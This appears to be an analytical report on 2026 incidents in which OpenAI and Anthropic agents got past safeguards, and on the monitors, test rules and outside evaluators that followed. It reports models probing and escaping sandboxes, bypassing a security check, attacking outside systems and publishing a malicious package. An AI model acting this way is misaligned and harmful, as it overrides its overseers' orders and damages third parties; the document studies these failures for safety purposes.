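Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to want control anyway, since badly controlled agents make expensive mistakes. The events of 2026 cast some doubt on this expectation, because the agents went wrong at the companies that knew them best.

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn that repairing one part of an AI system can weaken another. For example, letting a model look up documents may make its answers more accurate, but a stranger can hide instructions in a document and the model may follow them. The paper offers a framework but no new data. The STPA studies of AI agents also lacked operational data, so the two companies' accounts of real incidents are valuable despite their gaps.

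### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when the company began limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods.

In one test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. But the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model followed those instead. Its *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the result.

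The Tupolev's crew near Überlingen also had conflicting instructions, and a clear rule about which to follow might have saved them. Such a rule would probably not have been enough for this model, which already had a direct order from OpenAI and a sandbox restricting it.

On another task, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and bypassed a security check that blocked it. OpenAI realised that checking one action at a time was not enough, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

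The company stopped using the model internally. Its engineers turned the incidents into tests, trained the model to remember its instructions through long tasks, and made it easier for users to see what it was doing. They also added a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

Like TPWS on the railways, this monitor stops the agent before a person reviews the problem, which suits an agent that works faster than anyone can read. It may also share the weakness of TPWS, because the user decides whether to continue and usually wants the task finished. OpenAI has been adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often, which should help them take each pause seriously. Counting how often users continue after a correct alert would show whether they do.

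The evidence that the changes worked is thin. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and reported that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour. It gave no counts, and rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to stop every program it was allowed to stop on the machine it was using, and failed only because the command timed out. That rating may be fair for the machine involved, but it would be wrong for the same command on a machine running something important.

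OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access. That is encouraging, but a model that was still dangerous could also go a few weeks of limited use without a serious circumvention.

The repair also covered only part of the company's work. OpenAI disclosed another failure on 21 July, the day after its post, according to the dates in a letter to Anthropic from US Representative Casar's office. Models had escaped from a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The post was about internal use of one model, so the disclosure doesn't contradict it, but it shows that a successful repair in one part of a company is little evidence about the rest.

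California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If that count is roughly right, OpenAI has the data to make the before-and-after comparison that its July post lacked.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) describes what the company changed. A later assessment by the company examines four incidents in which its Claude models got into outside organisations' systems.

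All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in the public versions, as is normal in such tests. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.

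Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules for its partners:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and partners check this before every evaluation.
- Partners confirm that the task can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for a solution somewhere it shouldn't.
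- Each prompt lists the permitted targets and actions.
- A monitor watches each run, and ends it and alerts a person if the agent goes out of scope.

Under the rules, partners should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves a connection open, the claim about access becomes false, and the model has a reason to think that whatever it finds is part of the simulation. In STAMP terms, the testers had given the model a wrong process model. The instruction not to access the internet remains valid even when the configuration is wrong.

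Anthropic had started a large security effort in April, before it knew about any of these incidents, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. By its own account, that effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, so detection was slow. One incident happened in April, but according to Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Another happened in January and came to light in August. In the terms of the earlier delay calculation, detection took months, while Anthropic made its first repairs within weeks.

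Anthropic later tested its repairs against the three incidents it had studied in depth and reported that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. It also ran newer models in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

That is a large improvement, though 30% is still high. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate what they would do to a real target. But Mythos 5 had also said its target was simulated, when it was real. Neither figure measures how often outside organisations come to harm under the new rules.

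Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Researchers reran parts of each incident, in some cases with clearer evidence, to see whether the model would stop.

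| Model | How it treated its target | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company, but assumed the test allowed an attack on it | It attacked much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised the attack |
| Internal research model | Decided that it was on a replica of the internet, then realised it was not and stopped | It usually carried on, so stopping may have been luck |
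| Claude Mythos 5 | Wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation | It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |

Better instructions would probably have prevented much of what Opus 4.7 did, just as accurate information would have helped the Moerdijk operators. Mythos 5 is a harder case because it had good evidence and continued anyway. Isolating the test would have stopped both models, and Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

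### Approving an agent's actions

Many agents ask a person for permission before they act. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approve 93% of these requests. This rate doesn't show whether users are paying attention, since most requests are presumably harmless. But a user who approves about thirteen requests for every one they refuse is watching for rare events, and people are bad at that.

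Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This could be a sensible change from approving every step to intervening when something looks wrong. But intervening works only while somebody is watching, and the runs in the four Claude incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

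The amount of work to check is also growing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an 11-week investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. These estimates are self-reported, come from informal polls and interviews, and measure productivity rather than lines of code. But if the work to check grew in proportion, a reviewer who used to spend three hours a week would need 36.

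Human review has already fallen behind in one part of Anthropic's work. Its models learn by attempting tasks in training environments, and a badly made environment can reward cheating. Automated checks flagged suspicious environments, and a person decided what to do about each. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Telling them to be more careful would not have given them more time. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair.

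The search for past incidents was too large for people to do themselves. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer examination. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them all. Using Claude for the search was probably the only practical choice, but a model may share blind spots with the closely related models it is checking.

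Kasneci and Kasneci would reserve people's attention for the actions that need it. Software could take low-risk actions automatically, a person would confirm medium-risk ones after seeing the evidence, and high-risk ones would need an independent check. A control outside the model would enforce these rules, so the model could propose an action but never authorise it.

This follows from the earlier review formula, in which checking everything can add errors when most decisions are already right. Grading the risk is the hard part, because each step in OpenAI's incidents could look harmless on its own. It may be easier to require approval at boundaries, such as before an agent publishes something, spends money or connects to a new system.

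### Outside evaluators

Until autumn 2026, most of what the public knew about these repairs came from the companies that made them. That September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access. Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, so they could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models, for example on whether it monitors every use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had already assessed whole companies at intervals instead of single models at release.

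Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may object to in public. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of the three tiers need permission to publish.

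This is a clear improvement on the older terms. Under those terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing from it.

An early result suggests that outside review can produce real disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November under a separate arrangement with extensive access to private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't fully check the wider investigation behind these findings. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating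 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
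| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitoring |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour miss |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The first projects are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

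Critics objected most to the limits on talking to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI must be involved before Apollo's assessors have any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without being pre-approved by the company. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, said the company now seemed to want to quietly walk back its promise of employee-like access. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

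Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), also restrict what it can publish from conversations with staff. Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of the September promise, which seems right. These limits matter because staff often know how people use a safeguard in practice, as the train drivers did when they released the brakes and continued. An employee is less likely to admit to such a shortcut if the employer will hear about the conversation.

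The published terms mostly cover what evaluators can see and report. Human oversight also requires someone to intervene, and that role still belongs to the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in developers' decisions. Companies also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that pressed hard for a pause might reasonably worry about losing its next contract.

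### Can redesign replace a trustworthy model?

Unlike most of the machines described earlier, an AI agent may keep looking for ways around its safeguards. Repeated attempts make a weak barrier much less effective. If each attempt to get out of a sandbox has an independent 1% chance of success, an agent that makes a hundred attempts has about a 63% chance of getting out.

Adding barriers may also help less than it seems to. Two barriers that each stop 90% of harmful actions let 1% past both if they fail independently, but 10% if whatever defeats the first also defeats the second. Anthropic's tests show that some monitors can miss serious misbehaviour.

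Agents can also act faster than people can review their work. A person who reviews an agent's work the next morning can't prevent what it did overnight, and the earlier STPA study of a coding agent identified late shutdown as an unsafe action. Automatic pauses help, but only for actions the monitor recognises.

A repair may also work only for the model that prompted it. OpenAI's sandbox was adequate until it was used with a model that didn't give up. Outside reviews also go out of date as new models are trained. METR's review in November covered the models of mid-July, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had by then finished training at least two more. Airlines, by contrast, used the same version of TCAS for more than a decade.

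An agent that could act against its overseers would be worse still. Apollo Research warns that a misaligned model might set up unauthorised copies of itself inside a company or corrupt the training of its successor. The incidents of 2026 are only limited evidence of this risk. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. OpenAI's model told the user that it was bypassing a security check. These agents treated safeguards as obstacles to finishing a task, which is dangerous but different from plotting against their overseers.

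Anthropic accepts much of the objection. It describes secure infrastructure in its assessment as one of several necessary layers, and concludes that Claude should behave well even when the other layers fail. In its simulation, replacing the model without changing the test setting cut harmful behaviour from about 80% to 30%, which supports this conclusion. Kroll and colleagues are right that a model test can't establish safety, but their dismissal of risk "from AI" fits this result poorly.

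The best reply to the objection is that nobody yet knows how to confirm that a model is trustworthy. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. A developer who relied only on the model's good character would have had no other safeguard when that character turned out worse than expected. Removing an agent's internet access also prevents misuse of that access whatever the cause, as long as the barrier holds.

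Developers can also rebuild the training process. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems and tried to get round safety monitoring, which the company's public models did not do to the same degree. Poor quality control in a training department can therefore contribute to bad behaviour in the model. The April freeze was an organisational change intended to produce a better model, but it did not prevent the incidents, which Anthropic suspects were partly due to flawed environments that remained.

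How much redesign can achieve depends on what the agent can do. If it only drafts code on an isolated machine and a person can discard its work, barriers and review can be enough even if the model is fairly untrustworthy. An agent that maintains a company's security systems has access to the barriers, so its developer also needs good evidence that the model is trustworthy.

### Models that nobody can recall

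All these repairs depended on the developer still controlling the model. Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer can't pause those copies, monitor them or force anyone to install a correction. Tesla's recall reached nearly all the affected cars because the company could send them new software, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it can keep the old version.

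A minor episode at OpenAI shows how quickly a release becomes impossible to undo. One of the company's models posted a result to GitHub. OpenAI soon withdrew it, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited the result, and a competitor's AI model also copied the method. This result was harmless, but withdrawing a dangerous one would have been no more effective.

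A hospital that runs a model from published weights can still retrofit the system around it by changing the model's permissions, staffing and procedures. The developer also can't replace the hospital's copy without warning, so the hospital's tests stay relevant for longer.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also strengthen society's defences against misuse, since they doubt that governments can restrict access to capable models for long. Their approach works best where defenders can move quickly. An email provider can improve its fraud filter in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. The approach also makes people who had no say in a model's release responsible for the repair.

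The argument for deploying first and correcting later is weakest for published weights, because a developer can't withdraw them. A developer that is unsure about a model can first offer it through its own service, where it can still withdraw it, and publish the weights after seeing how people use the model.
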